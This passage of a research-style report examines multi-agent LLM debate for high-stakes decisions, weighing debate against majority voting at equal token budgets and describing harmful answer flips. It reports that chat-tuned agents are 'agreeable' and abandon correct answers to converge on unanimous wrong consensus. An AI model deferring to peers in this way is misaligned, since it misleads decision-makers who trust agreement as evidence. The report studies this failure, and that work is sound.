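# The safety of multi-agent LLM debate in high-stakes decisions

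## What multi-agent debate is and why it is proposed for high-stakes decisions

In multi-agent debate, several large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote among them or a separate judge then decides the final answer. The participating models, called agents, are often copies of a single model, in which case their answers differ only because text generation involves chance. The method needs no extra training and no access to a model's internals, so anyone who can send text to a model can run it.

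*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Some researchers expect the agents to reach a common answer, some do not, and some put a judge in charge of the exchange. The review counted any discussion in which two or more AI agents work on the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This definition excludes one-way feedback and a single model reflecting on its own answer.

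### The standard procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in 2023, describes the usual starting point for multi-agent debate. Each agent first answers the question independently and gives its reasoning. A program then sends each agent a new prompt containing the other agents' full responses and asks it to update its answer, using their reasoning as "additional advice". This step can be repeated. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer is used.

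Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put the same procedure in symbols. Let $q$ be the question and $l_i$ the model behind agent $i$, with $N$ agents in all. The first response is a random draw from the model's possible outputs:

$$g_i^0 \sim l_i(P_{\text{start}}(q))$$

In each later round $t = 1, \dots, T$ the agent draws again, and this time the prompt also contains its own last response and everyone else's:

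$$g_i^t \sim l_i(P_{\text{debate}}(q,\ o_i^t,\ g_i^{t-1})), \qquad o_i^t = \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i}$$

The group's answer is the majority among $g_1^T, \dots, g_N^T$. The update does not use the correct answer, so the only source of correction is the models' ability to tell a good argument from a bad one.

One of the examples from Du and colleagues is an exam question about a patient with a suspected enlarged salivary gland under the jaw. Can a clinician feel the enlargement (A) from inside the mouth, (B) from outside, (C) both ways, or (D) not at all, so that only an X-ray would show it? Agents 1 and 3 answer C, and agent 2 answers B. Now agent 2 reads two responses in favour of C, while agents 1 and 3 each read one for C and one for B. Agent 2 switches, the others stay, and the group returns C, which is correct. In a further round every agent would read two Cs, and the latest responses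 would no longer contain any case for B. (Du and colleagues count the first answers as round one, so they call the debate up to agent 2's switch a two-round debate. In the notation above the first answers are round zero and the same debate has $T = 1$.)

### Voting without discussion

Agent 2's changed answer did not affect the result. Two of the three first answers were already C, so a majority vote on them would have returned C without any discussion. The simplest alternative to debate is to collect several answers from models that never see each other's output and return the most common one. This is called independent voting, or self-consistency when all the samples come from one model. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats it as a debate with zero rounds, so the effect of discussion is the difference between the vote at $T = 0$ and the vote after $T$ rounds.

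Debate sometimes produces a correct answer that a vote over the agents' first answers would miss. One question in the paper by Du and colleagues puts six positive integers on the faces of a cube and labels each corner with the product of the three faces that meet there. The corner labels add up to 1001, and the agents must find the sum of the faces. Their first answers are 18, 1001 and 31, so a vote would be tied. After one exchange, all three give the correct answer, 31. The corner labels sum to the product of three numbers, each the total of two opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13 = 31. This argument is hard to find but easy to check, and it is reasonable to expect debate to do best on problems of this kind. In an arithmetic example, 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, the agents begin with 236, −214 and 210 and all end on the correct 160. A vote over the first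 answers could not have returned 160, because no agent had proposed it.

Debate looked promising in 2023 partly because of such cases and partly because of the averages. Du and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, with three agents that each answered once and revised once. They took six samples for the vote so that both methods used six model calls. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

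| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 | 29.3 |
| One agent rechecking its answer | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 | 38.8 |
| Independent voting | 75.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 36.0 |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 | 45.2 |

Debate came first on every task. It also beat voting on two further sets of school mathematics problems (81 against 76, and 84 against 76) and, with GPT-4 in place of GPT-3.5, on exam questions and competition mathematics. The margins are uncertain, though, because the arithmetic, school mathematics and exam sets had a hundred questions each. Debate's lead over voting in school mathematics was four questions, and each score has a standard error of nearly four points. The cost comparison counted only the text that agents generated, but a debating agent also has to read the other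 agents' answers, and most services charge for that text too.

### Agreement, opposition and panels

The agents in Du and colleagues' design have no side to defend and are prompted towards a shared answer. Other designs assign agents opposing positions and have a judge, either a model or a person, read the exchange and decide. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way for people to check the work of powerful AI systems. Among the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, 38.4% include a judge. One has a prosecution and a defence argue over whether a news item is fake. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) simulates a juvenile court, with fixed roles and seven turns, to reach decisions from tabular records. It uses 11 to 14 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single prompt does, but it leaves a full log that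 a person can inspect.

Making agents take opposing sides guarantees that one of them argues against the leading answer. It may also force an agent to argue for something false and, as Motger and colleagues point out, can impose a conflict that the task does not contain. The forms of debate are not interchangeable. When Du and colleagues tested a rival design with an affirmative agent, a negative agent and a moderator, it scored 51.5% on arithmetic, against 81.8% for their own. The gap may exaggerate their advantage because they were judging a competitor, but even a much smaller gap would make it unwise to apply results from one form to the other.

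In a panel, each agent receives a professional role, such as cardiologist, radiologist, contract lawyer or auditor, so that the agents raise different considerations. Du and colleagues tried a mild version on exam questions, telling the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. A role adds less than its name suggests, because it is usually just a few lines of instruction. In 81.5% of the designs surveyed by Motger and colleagues, all agents within a debate run on the same underlying model, so a cardiologist and a radiologist built this way have the same knowledge and the same gaps. One study in that survey found that distinct roles alone may not produce distinct reasoning.

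Any of these choices can be combined with any way of ending a debate. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems use a majority vote, a judge or consensus, meaning that no agent disagrees. The term "debate" therefore covers a medical panel that ends with a vote, a chief physician's ruling or unanimous agreement.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

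Most research on multi-agent debate still concerns general knowledge and mathematics. In applied fields, according to Motger and colleagues, designers mainly add debate to improve reliability by catching errors that a single model would miss. That is why it attracts people who work on high-stakes decisions. In medicine, researchers have used it for diagnosis, partly in the hope that additional agents will counter the biases of the first. *L-MAD* (2026) compares debate structures for legal reasoning. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) has ten agents construct a stock portfolio. In another experiment, six agents judge which of two model-written replies is better, a kind of judgment that developers rely on to rank systems. Okawa describes debate as moving from proof of concept into real-world use.

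A decision is high-stakes when an error would do far more harm than a delay, some errors are irreversible, and the right answer is often unknown when someone has to decide. For example, waiting two days for a second biopsy reading usually does little harm, but a surgeon who removes a healthy organ cannot put it back, and the pathologist's report that would settle the matter arrives after the operation. The decision to send someone to prison has the same three features.

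Decisions in other fields are less clearly high-stakes, and the field alone does not settle the question. An investor can sell a badly chosen share at a loss, though delay is sometimes the larger cost. A pension fund that commits its members' savings for ten years cannot reverse its choice so easily. One grade on one chatbot reply matters little, but thousands of grades may matter a great deal if they decide whether a company releases a model, since a released model may be impossible to recall.

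By contrast, debate became known through the tests in the table above, where every question has an answer key and a wrong answer loses one point. Motger and colleagues note that evaluations of legal reasoning and other open-ended tasks rely on weaker substitutes, including the verdicts of other language models. The evidence for debate is therefore strongest where mistakes are easy to spot and have minor consequences.

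### The pull of agreement

Someone who must make a decision without being able to check the answer will look for another sign that it is sound. In debate, that sign is agreement among the agents, which is common. Du and colleagues based their method on the experience of solving an exam problem in two ways, where getting the same result both times justifiably increases confidence in it.

Agreement between agents is stronger evidence that they are right when they reach their answers independently, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If three agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, then before any discussion all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. They are unanimous on 37% of questions, and their unanimous answers are right 93% of the time (0.343 / 0.370).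 If they then discuss each question and a lone dissenter always gives in to the other two, they become unanimous on every question and are right on 78% of them. A majority vote before discussion would have been just as accurate, but the user could have seen which questions split the agents two to one and known that the majority was right on only 70% of those.

Real agents do not always give in, but they do so often enough for the worry to be practical, and the founding paper already shows signs of it. Du and colleagues describe their agents as relatively "agreeable" and suspect that training on human feedback is the cause. On exam questions, an untuned version of the small Llama model reached 74.3% consensus after debate, and the version tuned for chat reached 100%. The chat model's debates gave the right answer 47.7% of the time on the same benchmark. If the 100% and 47.7% figures describe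 the same runs, more than half of the debates ended with every agent agreeing on a wrong answer. With GPT-3.5, the models' statistical confidence in their own wording also rose from round to round, so a user who checked it as a second indicator would have found that it supported the consensus.

A unanimous panel of agents with a fluent transcript is persuasive, much like a unanimous medical board. It offers a reason to act now and some protection from blame if the decision goes wrong. Both matter most when the truth cannot be established and the pressure to decide is high. Some of the people who build and study these systems have recognized this danger. *AgenticSimLaw* rules out use in real decisions without a rigorous fairness analysis, legal review and human supervision. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns against reading its results as proof that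 debate is inherently reliable in medical, legal or financial settings. It lists premature consensus among the problems that require stronger safeguards, and calls for external validation as well as human oversight.

Wynn and colleagues found that some groups of models did worse after debating than a vote on their first answers would have done. They conclude that debate remains a promising tool for improving models' reasoning, but that it should be applied carefully so that it is safe for the task and setting. This report examines that claim. Hardly anyone would dispute it, but it does not specify what care would involve in a hospital or a court. To be useful, the claim needs two additions that can be tested. The first is evidence that, for the task at hand, discussion adds something that a vote using the same amount of compute would not. The second is a way to recognise when the agents have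 agreed on a mistake, before anyone acts on it.

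## How much of the gain comes from voting and how much from discussion

A debate could raise accuracy in two ways. Several agents answer, which makes a vote possible, and the agents read one another, which makes correction possible. Voting alone can do a good deal. In the previous section's example, where three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is correct with probability

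$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 83.7% of the time with five agents, 90.1% with nine and 95.0% with fifteen. Accuracy rises because the majority outvotes the agents that err, not because any agent has learnt from another. If the agents are always right or wrong together, the vote is right 70% of the time, however many agents there are.

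Copies of one model fall somewhere between these cases. Their answers vary by chance, but they share the same knowledge and tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose a model gets two thirds of a set of yes-or-no questions right 95% of the time and the remaining third right only 20% of the time. Its average is still 70%, yet a vote of three scores 69.7% and a vote of fifteen 66.8%, because a larger vote is more likely to pick the wrong answer on the hard third. Voting corrects mistakes that a model makes occasionally, but it makes mistakes more likely on questions the model gets wrong more than half the time. Discussion would have to improve the answers to those questions to add something that voting cannot.

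Choi and colleagues prove that, with more than two possible answers, the vote's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, as long as agents are more likely to give the correct answer than any other. The probability of the correct answer can be well below half. But the guarantee is weak for small groups. With four options and a ten-percentage-point lead for the correct one, it applies only above 400 agents, so the gain from voting among five agents has to be measured by experiment.

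### A model in which discussion leaves average accuracy unchanged

The same paper has a theorem about discussion. It describes debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. In the model, each agent $i$ holds a positive weight $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ for every possible answer $k$, and gives answer $k$ with probability

$$P(y_i = k) = \frac{\alpha_i^{(k)}}{\sum_j \alpha_i^{(j)}}.$$

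The agent's "belief" in the correct answer, $p$, is the share of its weight on that answer. In each round it counts the answers it reads, its own included, and adds the counts to its weights. If its total weight is $S$ and it reads $n$ answers from agents whose average belief is also $p$, it can expect $np$ of them to be correct. Its expected belief after the round is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p.$$

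Suppose three identical agents each start with a weight of 7 on the correct answer and 3 on the wrong one, a 70% belief in the correct answer. If all three first answers are correct, which happens 34.3% of the time, each agent's belief rises to 10/13, or 77%. With two correct answers it becomes 69%, with one 62% and with none 54%. The average over the four cases, weighted by their probabilities, is still exactly 70%, although individual debates move the belief up or down.

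Discussion makes the vote slightly less accurate in this example, because all three agents move in the same direction during the exchange. A vote on their new answers is right 78.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before discussion. If the agents begin with the same 70% belief but little weight behind it (0.7 and 0.3 instead of 7 and 3), the vote's accuracy falls to 74.5% after one round. The average agent is as accurate as before, but the agents' errors are less independent, so voting cancels fewer of them.

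This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that agents respond to how many agents gave each answer and not to their reasons, so a correct answer has no more pull than a wrong one. If correct arguments are more persuasive than incorrect ones, the average rises. Choi and colleagues simulated an extreme case by using the answer key to stop any agent that had answered correctly from changing its answer. With their Qwen model, accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, averaged over seven benchmarks, compared with 77% for a plain vote. They also tried two rules that need no answer key, one of which has an agent keep its answer if it matches the previous majority. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but neither beat the vote on average.

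The second assumption is that an agent is as likely to be right as the average agent it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when each agent reads only some of the others or when the group is mixed. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and another 50%, each with a total weight of 10. After one exchange, the model predicts 86.7% and 53.3%. The weaker agent gains accuracy and the stronger one loses the same amount, so the average stays at 70%. Discussion can raise the average if the stronger agent is harder to persuade. With a total weight of 20 for that agent, the average rises to 70.8%.

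The theorem's prediction that average accuracy stays flat fits real models better on some tasks than others. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of Qwen agents stayed at about 80% on medical exam questions but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The published curves also begin at round one, while the paper's notation puts the first answers at round zero. In arithmetic, the agents averaged 54.0% at round one, although single runs of the same model scored 81.4%. If those two figures are comparable, the largest change happened before the curve starts. The theorem is best read as a neutral starting point. It shows that discussion has no built-in tendency towards the truth, so anyone who expects an improvement needs a reason why correct answers should spread more easily than wrong ones.

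### A vote of five against a debate of five

Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate directly on seven benchmarks, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a single run (averaged over five), a vote of five agents without discussion, and a vote of five agents after two rounds in which each agent read all the others' responses.

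| Benchmark | Qwen: single | Qwen: vote | Qwen: debate | Llama: single | Llama: vote | Llama: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Medical exam questions | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
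| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Choosing the better reply (HH-RLHF) | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

Across the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run averages 67.0%, debate 71.5% and the vote 74.7%. Voting added 7.6 points to the single-run average and discussion took away 3.1, leaving debate with a net gain of 4.5 points. Comparing debate only with a single run is misleading because debate includes several attempts at the question and a single run only one, so the gain from voting could be credited to discussion.

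Debate beats the vote in six combinations, ties in one and loses in seven. Its average deficit comes entirely from the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five benchmarks, the two methods' average scores are within a tenth of a point of each other. Some of the leads on either side are small. With Qwen, for example, debate's 1.1-point lead on the medical questions amounts to three questions out of 272.

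Results were much the same with larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B on school mathematics, a single run scored 75.7%, the vote 94.3% and debate 94.0%. After one round, debate among three GPT-4 agents always scored within about a point of a vote. Debate did somewhat better than voting on the medical questions when the agents were assigned professional roles, scoring 84.2% against 82.4% for a vote of the same agents.

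These results seem to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that debate scored 85% on school mathematics and voting scored 81%. Part of the explanation may be how a program extracts the answers. When Choi and colleagues scored their own Qwen runs with the earlier paper's extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. The earlier method had marked correct answers as wrong because it failed to find them in the text. Debate may have scored higher under that method because a second round gives an agent another chance to state its answer where the program can find it.

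Voting also requires answers that can be counted, and treatment plans and legal opinions rarely come in identical wording. In a small test on free text, Choi and colleagues had agents summarize 30 news articles, and the best agent's score changed little from round to round. A fair alternative to debate for free text is to collect several independent drafts and use one more model call to write an answer based on all of them, which involves some communication but no debate.

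### What a debate costs

A vote of five uses far fewer tokens than a debate of five, since the debate begins by producing those same five answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out how to count the difference. Let $K$ be the number of agents and $T$ the number of times each answers, the first answer included. One independent sample uses $c_p$ tokens for the prompt and $\ell$ tokens for the completion, the text the model writes. After the first answers, every call also has to read the latest messages of the other $K-1$ agents. The number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as the whole debate is

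$$K\,\bigl[\,T + r\,(K-1)(T-1)\,\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the completion's share of one sample's tokens, $\ell / (\ell + c_p)$.

Suppose three agents each answer three times, with a prompt of 500 tokens and completions of 500 tokens, so that $r = 0.5$. One independent sample uses 1,000 tokens. The debate's nine calls use 9,000 tokens, not counting the messages agents read from each other. In each of the six later calls, an agent reads two 500-token messages, which adds 6,000 tokens in all. The total is 15,000 tokens, as much as 15 independent samples. If each agent also rereads its own last answer, as in the standard procedure, the debate uses as much as 18 samples. If every call includes all the messages from all earlier rounds, it uses as much as 22.5 samples.

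The equal-compute baseline for a three-agent debate is therefore a vote among about fifteen samples. If errors are independent, this raises the accuracy the debate must beat from 78.4% to 95.0%. With real models the difference is usually smaller, because samples from one model repeat many of the same mistakes. *PACE* separately records thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples and calls to outside tools, and a debate may match its baseline on one of these but exceed it on another. For instance, a debate that uses as many tokens as its baseline can take longer, because fifteen samples can run at the same time while each round of a debate must wait for the previous one.

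The token budgets of the vote and the debate often don't need to match exactly. If the vote does at least as well with fewer tokens, the comparison counts against debate, and giving the vote more tokens would not change that. If the debate does better, the comparison is undecided until the vote has had at least as many tokens. By this rule, eight of the 14 comparisons in the table above count against debate, and the other six are undecided because the vote lost with a smaller budget. A later section includes such voting baselines in a test plan.

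### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this accounting to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies, including debates and other arrangements, such as a central agent that directs the rest. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 5.1 percentage points below votes and other sampled baselines, and 1.2 points below baselines held to the same limit on some resource. They did not beat the baseline in 74% of all these comparisons. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, but 53 of those leads disappeared when a sampled baseline replaced the single answer. Most of those 53 leads over a single answer had been small enough to be noise.

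The conclusion is less secure than the number of configurations suggests, because the nine studies are not a systematic sample, one of them supplies 180 of the configurations, and six set out as sceptical audits. The average was negative in all eight studies with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, but the range predicted for a new study still includes a positive result. The ninth study, which read accuracy and cost off published curves, favoured multi-agent systems by two points. Some collaborative designs, described in a later section, do show gains at an equal budget.

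One of the nine is *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*, Yubin Kim and colleagues' 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of how agent systems scale. The audit took 18 comparisons from it, on software and command-line tasks where both sides had the same limit on steps. Centrally directed agents were ahead in five and trailed by 4.2 points on average. These were tool-using teams, not debates, and some of the test sets were small. More broadly, Kim and colleagues found that collaboration stops helping on tool tasks once the underlying model is strong enough for a single agent to solve about 45% of them.

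### Direct tests at equal compute

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment on 250 difficult exam questions, with five copies of Llama3.1-8B that each answered three times. Debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982. At equal token use, debate scored an estimated 1.5 points lower than voting, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 points higher. Debate might have a small advantage that the test missed, but probably not a large one. The debates ended in consensus on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

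A control condition tested whether the content of the messages mattered by replacing peers' answers with answers to unrelated questions, cut or repeated to the same length. Accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points below real debate. This casts doubt on whether the agents were learning much from one another's arguments. However, the experiment comes from a single-author preprint and used one small model, and results could differ for stronger models.

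*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is a broad study, covering 23 open models from eleven developers. In each debate, three agents answered three times each. The control was a vote over nine samples, so both methods used nine answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the 23 models.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
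| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Debate was clearly better than a single agent wherever there was room to improve, but no better than a vote among nine answers. Comparing the two methods at an equal number of attempts favored debate, which used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting because its agents had to read one another's answers.

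Contrary to the martingale model, these debates moved the average agent towards the truth. Agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one nearly twice as often as the reverse. In a separate test with ten mixed groups, the first exchange raised the group's accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%, and further rounds added nothing. So discussion can improve on a vote over the same first answers, but using the same number of tokens to collect more votes helped at least as much.

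The same held when the group contained different models. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 groups of three models and compared each debate with nine votes from the same three models. The debates scored 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, and the difference was nearly the same on a second set of problems. Mixing models still helped, since some groups of weaker models beat their own best member by more than ten points, but more of that improvement came from voting than from debate. Debate did significantly better than voting in one arrangement, where groups of four models with the weakest one duplicated gained 2.8 points on exam questions.

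A technical fault at first made debate look worse than it was. A model can process only a limited length of text at once, and some transcripts grew so long that agents had no room left to answer. The scoring program counted their blank replies as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points, but the two were level after the experimenters raised the limit and repeated the affected runs. An extraction fault in the earlier school mathematics results had the opposite effect, making debate look better than it was.

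Extra tokens can also go to a single agent that thinks for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares this approach with multi-agent systems on questions that require several facts in sequence. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. In the paper's version of debate, two agents answered and criticized each other, and another model call chose the final answer. The table averages four models over two benchmarks.

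| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent (% correct) | Debate (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

Debate leads at a limit of 100 tokens, but neither system can reason usefully in so few, so the lead has little practical meaning. From 500 tokens upwards the single agent is slightly ahead on average, though not for every model. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9% alone and 47.0% in debate on the harder benchmark. Its score alone rose to 45.5% when it was encouraged to analyse the question at greater length before answering. The limits are maximums, not measurements of the tokens used, and they exclude the text that debating agents read. Tran and Kiela report that the single agent generally used much less of its allowance, which makes its results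 more impressive.

These tests make a strong case against assuming that a debate's gains come from discussion, at least for questions with short, checkable answers. They are not fully independent, since the audit of nine studies includes the results of both Choi and colleagues and Tran and Kiela. Most also use models far weaker than today's best. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models deliberately, because a model that already answers nearly everything correctly leaves debate little to improve. It is still unknown whether stronger models argue more productively on problems that are hard for them.

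### When discussion can add information

In most of these experiments, every agent reads the same question and nothing else, which limits what they can tell one another. If three agents read the same patient file, one may point out a blood result the others overlooked, but it cannot tell them about a symptom that is missing from the file.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the limit formally. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the evidence that all agents have and $X_1, \dots, X_K$ the evidence that each has alone. Conditional mutual information, written $I(\cdot\,;\cdot \mid \cdot)$, measures how much one thing reveals about another beyond what is already known. If

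$$I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0,$$

then the transcript reveals nothing about $Y$ beyond the shared evidence either. The agents wrote the transcript from their evidence and some randomness, and processing evidence cannot create new information about the answer. Tran and Kiela use the same principle to argue that a perfect reader of the full context never does worse than a perfect reader of messages derived from it.

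Both arguments apply to perfect readers, which language models are not. In the previous section's cube puzzle, agents corrected one another even though they all had the same question, because one had found an argument that the others had missed but could recognize. The exchange supplied computation, as further samples or longer thinking would. The equal-compute experiments matter because the theorem doesn't establish which of these is the best use of a given number of tokens.

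The case for a single agent also weakens when the input text is badly corrupted. Tran and Kiela corrupted the context given to a Qwen model and compared one agent with a chain of agents working in steps. The single agent did better when random words replaced 30% of the tokens, but the chain did clearly better at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. The chain was not a debate, so these results only indirectly support using debate on messy records.

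Discussion can help when agents have different evidence, which may be useful only in combination. For example, three agents might each see one coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. An agent that knows only one or two of the tosses can do no better than guess, but if all three agents report what they saw, any of them can answer.

Real agents may not report what they saw. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a hidden profile, a task from research on human groups in which the shared facts point to the wrong choice and the private facts to the right one. Five Llama agents chose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. Each agent also saw two of six other criteria, which favoured the best candidate. The table shows the results on 200 cases.

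| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 |
| Random choice | 25.0 |
| Debate with messages from unrelated cases | 24.8 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2 |
| Vote of five with split evidence | 7.7 |
| Vote of 30 with split evidence | 1.0 |

Voting fails here because the wrong answer is the most likely one, so more votes make it more certain to win. Debate did better than voting but worse than guessing and worse than debate with irrelevant messages, so its advantage over voting does not show that the agents pooled their evidence. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. Most first answers named the decoy, and reading the other agents' answers mainly kept agents from abandoning this shared mistake. An agent whose four peers also named the decoy abandoned it just 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when irrelevant messages replaced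 the peers' answers.

A second model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, solved all 50 cases it attempted when it had the full evidence, but none when the evidence was split among debating agents. It put 94% of its text into private reasoning that the other agents never saw. These are small models on an artificial task, but the results suggest that discussion helps only when agents hold different evidence, share it, and use what they receive.

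A hospital or law firm has little reason to split a file that one agent can read in full, because dividing it among specialists creates a communication problem. Splitting makes more sense when the file is too long for one model, or when privacy rules require its parts to be kept separate. In those cases, a system could require each agent to list its relevant facts before any agent proposes an answer, and the designers could then check whether the lists are complete.

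Agents can also get evidence from outside the group by searching a database, doing a calculation or running code against tests. This can help a debate reject mistakes that sound convincing, but a fair comparison gives the same tool to the single agent or the voting agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried a checked version of debate on 80 programming tasks with information split between agents. It scored 8.7 points above a control that used irrelevant messages, but the interval ran from 1.3 points below to 18.8 above, so the experiment was too small to establish a benefit.

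## How correct answers are lost during debate

A debate can change many answers and still score no better than a vote. An agent's change from a correct answer to an incorrect one is a harmful flip, and the reverse is a corrective flip. The final score reflects only the difference between the numbers of corrective and harmful flips. If debate corrects ten wrong diagnoses in a hundred and makes ten correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same, but ten patients are worse off than they would have been without it.

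Wynn and colleagues looked for harmful flips in groups of unequal ability. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which on their own answered 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% of exam questions correctly. They had each group answer 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and discuss them for two rounds, and repeated the test with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a vote on the first answers, then from a vote after the debate.

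| Group | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
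| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

After debate, accuracy fell in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on exam questions and in four on school mathematics. The largest fall was on exam questions, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents went from 40.0% (standard error 2.1) to 28.0% (1.2). The largest gain was also on exam questions, where a group with one agent of each kind went from 57.8% (3.1) to 63.4% (2.1). If the scores before and after debate are treated as independent, the fall is about five standard errors and the gain about one and a half, so the evidence for the fall is much stronger. Three Mistral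 agents ended at 24.4% on the exam questions, about the score expected from guessing among four options.

Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can hurt performance even when stronger agents outnumber weaker ones. The table clearly supports this only for groups of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, which lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every benchmark, about twice as much as groups of three Llama agents. Where GPT agents held a majority, scores changed by no more than 2.2 points in either direction, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

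Even the group that gained the most from debate, rising to 63.4%, scored below one of its own members, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 82.6% alone. No group with only one GPT agent matched that agent's solo score on any benchmark, before or after discussion.

### Which agents give up a correct answer

Wynn and colleagues compared each agent's answers from one round to the next. Most agents that began with a wrong answer stayed wrong. Agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to a correct one. These harmful switches were more frequent in the second round, when some agents gave up correct answers they had defended in the first.

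Harmful flips minus corrective flips, as a share of all answers, equals the fall in the average agent's accuracy. The excess of harmful flips is therefore nearly the same fact as the falling scores and does not explain them. An explanation has to identify when agents flip. The clearest pattern is that a correct agent was more likely to abandon its answer the fewer of the other two agents shared it. The effect varied a good deal. On school mathematics, the GPT and Mistral agents made far fewer harmful flips than the Llama agents.

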